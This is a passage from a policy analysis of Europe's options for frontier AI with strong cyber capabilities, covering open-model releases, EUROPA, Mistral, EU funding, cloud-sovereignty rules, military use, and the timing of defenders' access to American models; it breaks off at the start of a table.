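A European limit on open models would bind European developers, but anyone could still download GLM-5.3. The added danger of a new open model therefore depends on how much better it is at cyberattacks than the models already available. If it is no better, the case for publishing it is strong, because Europe gains a trustworthy alternative to Chinese models at little extra risk. If it is clearly better, it would be worth delaying publication by several months and giving early access to the people who maintain important software. This rule lets the least cautious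 developer in the world set the standard for everyone else. A fixed limit would avoid that problem, but only if China and the United States accepted it too.

### What EU policy leaves open

The Action Plan encourages the use of open models but does not specify when developers should publish them. The European Commission expects criminals to benefit as open models improve, but it sets no level of cyber ability above which a developer should delay or refuse publication. The Blueprint offers little guidance on this question because it concerns developers that choose their users, and developers cannot choose who uses a model they release openly.

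The AI Act requires the developer of a very capable open model to reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office could object to a dangerous release, but it would have to do so before publication.

The Commission may face this choice itself, because it has given public computing time to EUROPA, a project to build an advanced European open-source model. It could state in advance which cyber test results would delay the release of the weights, and who could use the model in the meantime.

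## Can Europe build its own frontier supply?

EUROPA is one of three main European efforts to build advanced AI. By early December 2026, none was known to have produced a replacement for Mythos, and only the French company Mistral had models that a grid company could use.

| Effort | Purpose | Computing power | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Commercial models, many of them open-weight | 13,800 Nvidia chips in one data centre near Paris | €1.7 billion from investors in 2025, $830 million borrowed in 2026 | Models already on sale |
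| EUROPA | An open model in all 24 official EU languages | Up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year | The prize is computing time | Chosen on 19 June 2026 |
| European Future AI Initiative | A non-profit research laboratory | Possibly 100 million chip-hours a year for five years | Over €1 billion, partly in computing time and engineering help | Launched on 2 December 2026, to start work in 2027 |

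### Mistral

Mistral's investors valued it at nearly €12 billion in September 2025, according to ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse*. The largest investor was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, which put in €1.3 billion. aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* (2026) reports the loan for the Paris data centre, but it is a commentator's newsletter and so a weaker source.

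The reports of ENISA's tests give no scores, so it is hard to say how many months Mistral is behind the leaders in cybersecurity. But the leading open models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and Mistral's open models are presumably further behind. Size is a poor guide to capability, since Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights, more than twice as many as the Chinese GLM-5.3.

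Mistral may have a stronger product for security work. In May, Semafor described a model that Mistral was discussing with European banks as similar to Mythos. But such talks are weak evidence of what a model can do, and a bank would want to see it find flaws that GLM-5.3 misses.

### EUROPA

The Italian company Domyn leads the EUROPA consortium. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026) says the consortium's model will perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" and be openly available. Applicants had to propose a model with more than 400 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 is too small to meet that requirement.

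The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year (European Commission). JUPITER in Germany, the network's most powerful machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If the whole network is equivalent to 60,000 such chips, EUROPA would get the equivalent of up to 1,500 for a year. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 26 times as many, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

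With this much computing power, EUROPA is unlikely to match Mythos, although better training methods could make up part of that difference. A good open model in Maltese or Estonian would be useful even if it could not find flaws in power-grid software. Sovereign Compute also points out that the Commission chose a single winner, so there is no second project to fall back on if EUROPA fails.

### The European Future AI Initiative

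France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025. According to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it was due to start in late March 2026 and had the backing of 30 leading researchers by January. In July the Commission was still working with the two governments to set it up. France, Germany and five other countries launched the European Future AI Initiative in December with the Commission's support. This is probably the same project under a new name, because it keeps the non-profit form and much of the research agenda.

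Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the countries would pool time on public computers through a consortium, which would own the laboratory. The laboratory would hire researchers and choose projects. Private partners promise €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and the American chip company AMD.

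The 100 million chip-hours a year would equal about 11,400 chips running around the clock, several times EUROPA's share. The seven governments are still only studying this contribution. Its value would also depend on how many chips the laboratory can use together, since a large training run needs thousands in one place.

The laboratory's early themes are models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for science, and it will not try to copy Mythos. This is a reasonable use of public money, because private investors avoid research that takes a long time to earn a return, and a better training method could make later European models cheaper. But the laboratory will not give the grid company a tool for finding flaws any time soon. The founders have not decided whether to publish the weights of the models they train.

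Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is trying to create new developers instead. It launched a €125 million competition in May for companies that could become Europe's own OpenAI or DeepSeek, Euronews (2026) reported.

### Hundreds of billions against the sums committed

The Action Plan puts the cost of sovereign frontier capabilities at hundreds of billions of euros. For AI in cybersecurity, it lists only €200 million for research under two EU programmes and a share of €100 million that an EU fund will invest in defence technology companies. The Record compares these sums with the roughly $125 billion (about €110 billion) that Meta was expected to invest in 2026. At that rate, Meta would spend €300 million, the total of both EU sums, in a day. The comparison somewhat overstates Meta's spending on AI, because its figure includes computers that run social networks and advertising.

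The EU plans to spend far more on data centres. In July it opened a tender for seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. Income Magazine's *Pentru a rămâne în cursa inteligenței artificiale, Uniunea Europeană lansează o licitație* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that about €10 billion should come from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Four sites would each have computing power equal to at least 75,000 high-performance chips, and the other three at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total. A developer that rented one of the larger sites for a year would have more than 60 times the computing power that EUROPA won. But the first sites are not expected to open until 2028, and companies, universities and public bodies will share them.

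On 25 November the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy stakes in European companies. Its target size is €50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Europe plans $70.68 billion sovereign tech equity fund to boost quantum technology*. The Commission has not allocated a budget and hopes to have the fund working by the start of 2028, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*. Member states and the European Parliament must first approve the law that creates it. The fund would pay for quantum computing and other critical technologies as well as AI. If a fifth of the full €50 billion went to frontier AI, that would match about a month of Meta's investment.

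Delay makes it harder for Europe to build its own frontier models. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, in two years a budget that could pay for a frontier model today would cover about 8% of the cost.

Europe could become less dependent without leading the field, though. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, raised only about $560 million when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and its model is within months of the best American ones on cyber tasks. A European company that did as well would give hospitals and grid operators a model about as good as GLM-5.3 without the political objections to a Chinese one. Those hospitals and operators would still lack the newest abilities during the months when they matter most. The Commission's estimate makes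 more sense as the cost of competing at the frontier every year than as the cost of a solid fallback.

EU leaders have not settled which of these they want. The Action Plan says the EU must develop its own general-purpose frontier AI. But in September, Ursula von der Leyen said Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it (quoted in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, 2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special representative for industrial AI, wants Europe to put less effort into frontier models and more into using AI in industry. He also chairs Siemens, which sells industrial technology. IO+ reported that his proposals of 30 November still include raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%.

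An industrial model trained on years of equipment records might help the grid company predict which transformer will fail next. It would be of little use against an intruder with Mythos. Snabe may be right about where Europe can earn the most money from AI, but that does not solve the security problem.

### Which dependence would a European model remove?

To use a model, the grid company needs chips, a data centre, the model itself, and people who can maintain it, so a European model replaces only one of the four.

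| Layer | Main supply today | Would a European model end the dependence? | Effect of a foreign cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designs, manufactured mostly in Asia | No | Slow, because installed chips keep working |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Only if it runs on machines that Europeans own and operate | Immediate |
| Model | American closed models and Chinese open ones | Yes | Immediate for a hosted model, none for an installed copy |
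| Staff | Specialists whom American companies also want to hire | Partly, because training it builds up a skilled team | Gradual, as people leave |

Chips will be the hardest part to change. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Mistral planned its own cloud service around Nvidia processors, according to Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron* (2025). The Commission signed supply agreements for the gigafactories with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

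European alternatives are at an early stage. France's SiPearl and the Dutch company Axelera AI are preparing a server that combines their chips, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026). The server might run a trained model for the grid company. Training a frontier model is much harder, because thousands of chips must work together for months. Chips designed by a European company may still be made in Taiwan.

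If the United States stopped chip exports to Europe, the grid company could keep scanning, but Mistral would have trouble training its next model, and its current one would slowly fall behind.

A European supplier can also come under foreign ownership. Aleph Alpha was for years Germany's best-known developer of language models. The Canadian company Cohere bought it in April 2026, according to aicentral. A customer who had chosen Aleph Alpha because it was German would then have had a foreign supplier. EU governments can review and block foreign takeovers on security grounds, but an investor who cannot sell to the highest bidder may hesitate to invest. The proposed equity fund could help by giving founders another source of money.

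Skilled staff distinguish a European model from a downloaded one. A grid company that runs GLM-5.3 has the weights but cannot make the next version. A developer that has trained a large model in Europe has staff who know which experiments failed and can start on the next model even if every foreign supplier withdraws. These staff can also leave for California, so their pay and access to chips matter as much as the first model they build.

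### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), its main law for the cloud layer, on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American cut-off. The act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to steer public bodies towards services that foreign governments cannot disrupt. The EU could achieve the first aim without the second, because the draft does not restrict who may build the new data centres. Amazon or Microsoft could build many of them.

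The draft sorts cloud services for public purchases into four levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the conditions for each level. The table gives the Commission's estimates of the share of public-sector use that belongs at each one.

| Level | Main conditions | Share of use | Could an American provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited flaws to a foreign government | 70% | Probably |
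| 2 | All staff and equipment for the service in the EU; protection from foreign access to data and from foreign trade controls | 20% | With difficulty |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | 9% | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as a suitable partner |
| 4 | Control over all the software, with no foreign control over its development | 1% | No |

Every public body would have to assess the risks before buying. Level 1 would be the minimum, and the higher levels would apply where a service helps preserve public order, for example in energy, health or border control. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* places defence in the strictest level.

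The level 2 condition on trade controls describes the June cut-off almost exactly. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) notes that a provider's ability to meet the conditions depends less on its engineering than on its ownership and home country. An American company must obey the Commerce Department wherever its servers are, so to meet them it might have to hand the service to a European operator that has its own copy of the software and needs no American help. Developers have not offered that for their strongest cyber models.

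At level 3, the Commission could recognise a foreign country only if that country cannot force cloud providers to degrade or interrupt their services. After June 2026, the United States would struggle to pass that test.

The draft also favours European suppliers by requiring public bodies to give some credit for work done in Europe, such as research or the use of European hardware, when they compare bids for cloud and AI services. Its introductory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. This would decide close contests but would not keep out a much better model. An American model that earned none of the 15 points would still beat a European one that earned them all if it scored more than 15 points higher on the remaining 105, which cover matters such as quality and price.

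### Would the Act keep agencies from the strongest models?

The four levels could do this, but whether they would depends first on whether a hosted model such as Mythos counts as a cloud service. The draft grades cloud computing services, and a grid engineer who sends code to a model on someone else's servers is using a cloud service in the ordinary sense. But Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that the proposal leaves open whether access to a hosted model will face the same requirements as basic computing power.

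Suppose it does, and a national cyber agency wants to search an open-source program that thousands of public offices use. The code is already public, so level 1 should be enough, and an American model hosted in Europe could qualify. If the agency then wants to search the software that guards an external border, its risk assessment might require level 3. In that case, the agency could not use Mythos even if Anthropic were willing to supply it.

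The Act could keep Mythos away from the code that hostile states most want to attack, though it would not ban the model from public agencies. An agency would have good reasons to keep that code from a foreign company anyway, but it would then be searching its most sensitive system with a weaker model than the attacker's. Officials could reduce this disadvantage by sending a foreign model only the system's public components and searching the rest with an open model on their own machines. That takes skill and may miss flaws in how the components interact.

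An open model might not meet level 4, which requires the provider to show that no foreign company controls the development of its software. Z.ai alone decides how GLM develops. An agency that ran GLM-5.3 on its own disconnected server would probably fall outside these rules, because it would not be buying a cloud service.

Companies could come under similar rules. In November the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the Act proposed changes to it. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says the changes would require private operators in highly critical sectors to assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4. The grid company might need a high level for its substation control systems but not for its payroll. The changes are not yet the Parliament's position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On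 The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected adoption date for the final law. Legislators could still treat a tool that searches copies of code differently from a service that keeps a hospital running. If a foreign government cut off the search tool, work would stop until staff found another way to finish it, but losing a hospital's records system would leave doctors unable to see what drugs a patient takes. The trade-control condition therefore makes much more sense for the hospital service, while the confidentiality rules matter for both.

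### Why armed forces have the strongest case

A grid company can often wait out a short cut-off, but armed forces at war may not be able to. Their queries to a foreign company's model may also reveal their plans or the weaknesses of their ships. And the allied government that can order a cut-off may disagree with their own government about the war.

France has acted on this reasoning. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the forces and related agencies access to Mistral's models and software. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the work, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls. France therefore gets confidentiality and continuity, but from a model that is not the world's best. This trade-off suits translating intercepted messages or summarising reports, where a slightly weaker model makes little difference. It is less suitable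 for finding flaws in a missile's software, because an enemy could exploit a single flaw that the French model missed.

NATO has relied more on American suppliers. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. It also signed a contract with Google for a cloud service, disconnected from outside networks, at a NATO training and analysis centre in Poland. Even for a disconnected system, NATO will want updates, spare parts and specialists from the United States. However independent French forces become, they must exchange data with allies who use the American systems.

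The European Commission wants to support European AI for cyber operations and defence through its proposed European Competitiveness Fund. It also plans a working group with member states, ENISA and the European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps governments develop military capabilities together. The group is meant to address the security risks of using frontier models in defence and in critical systems with both civilian and military uses. It could usefully agree on which military tasks need a European model and which can use an American one on a disconnected machine. Each government would still buy its own models and could choose differently.

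### When a developer limits military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed that a developer can restrict how armies, as well as hospitals, use its models. The US Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

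On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the United States normally applies to firms with ties to hostile states. Anthropic sued. But by May the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos.

Both sides have respectable arguments. An elected government, unlike a company's managers, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. But Anthropic knows its models' failures better than a general does, and a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A European ministry has to plan for the dispute whichever side it favours. The Pentagon was a very large customer with the power of the US government behind it, and Anthropic still refused. A small EU country's defence ministry would have much less influence over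 the terms.

Anthropic's exceptions would also have given Europeans only partial protection. The surveillance limit applied to people inside the United States, and Anthropic supported the use of its models for lawful foreign intelligence, which, from Washington's point of view, includes a Dutch official's emails.

A European developer could refuse military work as well. Its engineers might object to autonomous weapons just as strongly, and a French company could set limits that the German army disliked. An army with its own copy of the weights could usually keep using that version, whoever trained it. A domestic supplier becomes an advantage when the army needs the next version, because the government can use its own laws, contracts and courts to get it. The government could also use those powers to override limits that protect citizens, so parliaments would have to set the rules that the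 developer could no longer enforce.

### Who would test and restrict a European Mythos?

Suppose Mistral trains a model in 2028 that finds flaws as well as Mythos does. If Mistral put it on the EU market, it would have the same duties under the AI Act as Anthropic, including the duty to guard the weights. The Act would not cover a version built solely for the French military, so France would decide how to test that version.

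The AI Office would supervise the commercial model. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that France and Germany agreed in July to link their institutes for testing advanced models and to help strengthen the AI Office's expertise. They announced no joint projects or funding. The Record adds that the Commission has committed the AI Office to take part in an evaluation network that UK AISI coordinates.

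Outside testers would be valuable because those closest to the developers have conflicts of interest. France would be Mistral's customer, its political backer and one of its testers. The Commission awarded EUROPA its computing time, and the Commission's AI Office would have to decide whether EUROPA's model was safe to publish. Officials who have spent years asking for a European champion may find it hard to delay its best product. A German or British team would have less reason to be lenient with a French model, but Mistral would have to let the team test it before release.

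Theft would be a more urgent problem than it is for Mistral's open models, whose weights anyone can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the servers. It defined five levels of security and judged that the highest, which would protect against the most capable states, was not yet possible. CFG's paper on the Frontier AI Initiative warns that a European laboratory would attract spies.

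This is harder on public supercomputers, because hundreds of research groups need accounts on them. In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers in several European countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and some centres had to shut users out for days or weeks. A developer training a European Mythos would need its own closed section of such a machine, with vetted staff and tight control over anything that leaves it. These measures would cost money, slow research and fit badly with the openness that EUROPA promises.

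An intelligence service that uses a new model to find a software flaw can report it for repair, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The grid company needs the flaw repaired. The United States and Britain have each published a procedure for choosing between disclosure and secrecy. A European government with early access to a domestic model comparable to Mythos would have to make this choice far more often, and if it kept a flaw secret, other EU countries could remain exposed.

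The government of the developer's home country could also restrict its sales. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, national authorities license exports of listed goods, software and technology to countries outside the EU, and they can add their own controls for reasons of public security. Most transfers within the EU need no licence, so a German grid company would be better protected against a cut-off by the French government than by the US government. That protection would be incomplete, because EU law lets governments make exceptions for their essential security interests. A British grid company would lack it altogether, because the UK is outside the EU.

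Mistral would then have to choose its first users, as Anthropic did in April. European agencies and grid companies would expect access first. But to protect them, Mistral would have to report its findings early to the American companies that maintain much of the software they use, and might give those companies access to the model before most Europeans had it.

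## When should Europe put access before independence?

Mistral may one day train a model that matches Mythos, but hospitals and grid companies have to choose their tools before then. The choice depends on how many months defenders would gain by using an American model and how much harm losing access to it would do.

### How many months does access gain?

If the open-model lag that UK AISI measured holds, attackers get a comparable model four to seven months after a developer announces a new one. Waiting for access and making repairs both use up that time:

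time to spare = attackers' lag − wait for access − time for repairs

ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model, from April to September 2026. If attackers get a comparable model four to seven months after April and repairs take a month, ENISA's margin is between −2 months (4 − 5 − 1) and +1 month (7 − 5 − 1). At −2, attackers have a comparable model for two months before the flaw is repaired. A partner that Anthropic admitted on the first day had a margin of three to six months.

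| Route to a capable model | Time to spare if repairs take one month | If repairs take three months |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted at once | +3 to +6 | +1 to +4 |
| Three-month wait | 0 to +3 | −2 to +1 |
| Five-month wait | −2 to +1 | −4 to −1 |
| European model six months behind | −3 to 0 | −5 to −2 |

Relying on a European model that trails the best American one by six months has the same effect as waiting six months for access to the American one. If repairs take one month, the European model would have to trail by less than three to six months to leave any time to spare. Its developer would also have to keep the weights private, because otherwise attackers would get each new model on the same day as the grid company and could use it while the company was still making repairs.

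The calculation rests on the generous assumptions that the company finds its worst flaw on the first day of access and that attackers have no stolen or resold account. Allowing a month for repairs is also optimistic, since many of the companies in ENISA's survey took more than three months to install critical patches. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out repairs made abroad and the other strong models that ENISA had over the summer. It therefore applies best to code that nobody else examines, such as programs the grid company's own engineers wrote. A negative result doesn't make a scan pointless, because finding a flaw two months late is still better than leaving it open for years.

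### What a cut-off would cost

The June cut-off lasted 18 days. A partner given access immediately would still have 2.4 to 5.4 months to spare if it lost the model for that long. If it lost the model permanently on the first day, it would have to wait for an open model and would finish its repairs a month after attackers caught up. That delay is no worse than the middle of the range for a European model six months behind. The risk of a cut-off is therefore a poor reason to turn down access for finding and repairing flaws.

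For work that must go on every night, the company also has to weigh the damage a cut-off would cause. Suppose an American model that watches the grid company's network prevents €100,000 more damage a month than a European one would. If the US government cuts it off for 18 days each year, it still prevents about €1.1 million more damage over the other 347 days. The company should choose it unless 18 days with no model would cost more than that. If such a cut-off happens only once every five years, the company should choose the American model unless those 18 days would cost more than about €5.9 million.

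A single order in 2026 is hardly enough to estimate how often cut-offs will happen. An average rate could also mislead, because Washington might cut Europe off during a trade dispute or a war, when losing access would hurt the company most. A tested fallback would keep the loss small in any case.

### Secure American access first

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* argues mainly for this course. Its contributors wrote it between May and September 2026 without money from any government or company. Industry experts could comment but had no vote. According to Uuk, one of its authors presented it on 18 November to the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The strategy leaves out military AI, so it does not settle the question for military users, who have the most to fear from a cut-off.

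Experts who advised the AI Office also want secure access. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that they consider weaker models "an imperfect substitute" for those at the frontier. They want the EU to work out what leverage it has, then negotiate with trusted partners from a strong position. In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) call a break with American technology "strategically hollow autonomy" as long as Europe lacks the cheap electricity, data centres and well-paid specialists to replace it.

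Only the US government could guarantee access, because no developer's promise can override an export order. American export law has a possible model for such a guarantee, an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization that lets companies ship many controlled goods to close allies without a separate licence. A similar exception for European defenders would be worth more than any contract with a developer, although Washington could still withdraw it.

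So far, friendship with Washington has not provided such protection. In December 2025 the United States and six allies founded Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. The EU joined on 25 June 2026, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a translation of an article from the French site Mediapart. By then, Europeans had been without access to Anthropic's newest models for 13 days. The article calls the EU's membership a form of vassalage, which is strong language for a non-binding declaration. Britain's experience is stronger evidence, because it was a founding member and Washington still refused it an exemption in June.

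In the autumn the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries objected to the pact's vague definitions, its references to superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", commit to cooperating in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology, and propose five working groups, one of them on security.

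The declaration is not binding and promises no country a share of AI models or data centres, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* points out. The Italian article warns that European governments could coordinate restrictions with Washington without equivalent guarantees of access. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the alliance, expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA-ja dhe 9 vende nënshkruajnë marrëveshjen për sigurinë e zinxhirëve të furnizimit*, which relays the Financial Times. They had apparently not done so by early December. If they do sign, the working group on security would be a natural place to ask for an exception for defenders.

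### Build first

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November that Europe has the technology and talent it needs to lead in AI but lacks speed, funding and close coordination between governments (Boursorama). Emmanuel Macron wants European customers to give European technology companies their first big contracts. Mensch has a commercial interest in the argument, but it holds regardless of who makes it. A developer needs income to pay for its next model, and Mistral loses a potential customer each time a hospital signs with Anthropic.

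Others care more about who decides how AI develops. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the citizens' movement Eumans argues that a handful of companies and two governments should not set nearly all the terms. On this view, even perfectly reliable access to Mythos would leave Europeans with little influence over how fast its developer moves or what risks it takes.

Critics answer that Europe can't build everything. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* calls a domestic alternative to every technology "economically infeasible" and says that sovereignty means "leverage and choice" rather than ownership. Helberg says that digital sovereignty makes countries duplicate one another's investments and leaves them all mediocre, according to Telepolis.pl's *Europa idzie na wojnę z Chinami. USA sojusznikiem*. As an American official, he has an obvious interest in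 that conclusion. Timing is a better argument than either, because a European data centre that opens in 2028 can't help a grid company whose flaws attackers can find in 2027.

The Dublin meeting gave the leaders a chance to speed things up. António Costa had announced that it would deal with competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News). Ursula von der Leyen put the investment needed for technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. Costa agreed that Europe needs much more money and pointed to the EU's next long-term budget, InfoCom reported. But governments were already fighting over how much of that budget, which covers 2028 to 2034, should go to competitiveness, and the dispute had kept the plan for seven AI gigafactories from fully getting under way (The Indian Express, *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*).

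The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That leaves twelve weeks, which is a short time to settle a budget but would use up most of a defender's lead time on a new model. At its full target size, the equity fund that the Commission proposed later in November would cover a tenth of von der Leyen's €500 billion.

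European companies have started to invest some of their own money. ASML invested another €400 million in Mistral in September to keep its stake at around 11%, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). At a summit in Paris in December, the two companies said they would develop computing capacity in Europe for training models. They belong to a coalition of eight large firms that asked for lighter regulation instead of subsidies. Eighty companies presented thirty projects at the summit, worth just over €3 billion in total, a small sum compared with the Commission's estimate.

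Few of the people involved think they have to choose between access and independence. In September, France and the Netherlands called for European action on both the "development and access" of frontier models, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026). More than 35 founders and business leaders asked for access to frontier AI and more European computing power in one declaration, as Tech.eu's *€100B in company value, one shared ambition* (2026) reported. Pursuing both is reasonable on budget grounds, because an account with an American developer costs little compared with a data centre. But the two aims compete for customers. The preparatory note for the Dublin meeting included a question about how public bodies' purchases could support a European market for AI, and every contract with an American developer leaves less spending for that purpose.

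### Pool demand and testing with other middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should act together because the great powers would otherwise decide for them. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. For Mythos, this approach would mean the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea testing new models together and asking developers for common terms.

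Testing is the easier half because a team that has measured how well a model attacks substations can send its results to five governments at almost no extra cost. In Dublin, Estonia and Finland proposed something narrower, a common EU arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents.

Joint demand is harder, since each member may do better alone. Britain had early access through UK AISI, Japan's largest banks reportedly got Mythos while European banks waited, and both countries signed the San Francisco Declaration without the EU. Buyers acting together would also have had no power over the June order, but they could influence matters the developer decides itself, such as who gets access first and how long it keeps records.

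The EU is also seeking a global agreement. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, Brussels renewed its efforts after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, a win partly due to voters' worries about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw an opening to work with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face cross borders and will probably happen again. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them.

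The election may help less than Brussels hopes. Both Democrats and Republicans have backed tighter export controls, and an agreement on safety need not cover supply and could even make the strongest models harder to get. Slower development would not automatically help defenders either. Eunews reports that in September Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down, but only as far as America's lead over China allows. If American developers released their best models two months later while Chinese developers kept to their schedule, the attackers' lag would shrink from 4–7 months to 2–5. A partner given access on the day of release would then have 1–4 months to spare instead of 3–6. The delay would help defenders only if the developer used those two months to get flaws repaired.

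### Bargain with what others need

American AI companies cannot do without Europe's ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests using exports of this technology to obtain computing power. Europe could also use them to obtain access to models, supplying machines for America's chip factories in return for reliable access to Mythos. The Centre for Future Generations would begin by mapping who depends on whom, and its *AI preparedness* recommends investment to strengthen Europe's position in semiconductors.

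The strength of that position is disputed. The Science Talk's *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (2026), a blog post about a study for the Commission, gives Europe 80–90% of the market for semiconductor equipment and under 5% for cloud services and chips. The 80–90% figure is plausible for the machines that print circuits onto chips but surely too high for all semiconductor equipment, much of which comes from American and Japanese companies. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has "only limited leverage" in the AI supply chain.

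Withholding the machines would also work slowly. Chip factories would keep running on the ones they have, and the shortage would build up over years, whereas Washington can switch off a model in an evening. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source that its American subsidiary builds in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off parts. ASML would suffer early, since it earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would have to agree to put the country's most valuable company at risk for the sake of hospitals and grid companies across the EU.

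By late 2026, Washington was putting pressure on ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would make allies tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions. It would further limit ASML's sales to Chinese customers and its servicing of their older machines. Congress was adding the bill to the annual defence act, which it passes nearly every year. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the company could lose a lot of revenue.

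EU trade ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, on 30 November. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, quoted in The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He said Europe's own export controls were effective and there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). The Dutch trade minister said his colleagues agreed that this was a European problem, and his French counterpart promised a response if European companies were hurt.

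The dispute complicates any plan to use ASML as a bargaining chip, because the EU was using its influence to protect the company. But it also shows that Washington wants stricter controls on China, which the EU could offer in exchange for a standing exception that keeps American models available to European defenders. ASML and the Netherlands would bear most of the cost of that deal, while users in all 27 countries would benefit, so the other countries would probably have to compensate them. There is no sign that ministers made such an offer in November.

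Europe can also bargain with access to its market, and offering public contracts may work better than threatening a ban. A ban would hurt the hospitals that want the model. A large contract could go to a developer willing to place an encrypted copy of its model in a European data centre. The US government would have to allow the export of the weights, which makes this harder, but the contract would give the developer a reason to argue for permission.

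### Which uses should come first?

At the Paris summit, von der Leyen called for investment where the risks of dependence are greatest (CursDeGuvernare). Those risks vary more between uses than between countries. The ratings below are judgements based on how much each use gains from the newest model and how much an 18-day cut-off would harm it.

| Use | Gain from the newest model | Harm from an 18-day cut-off | What to put first |
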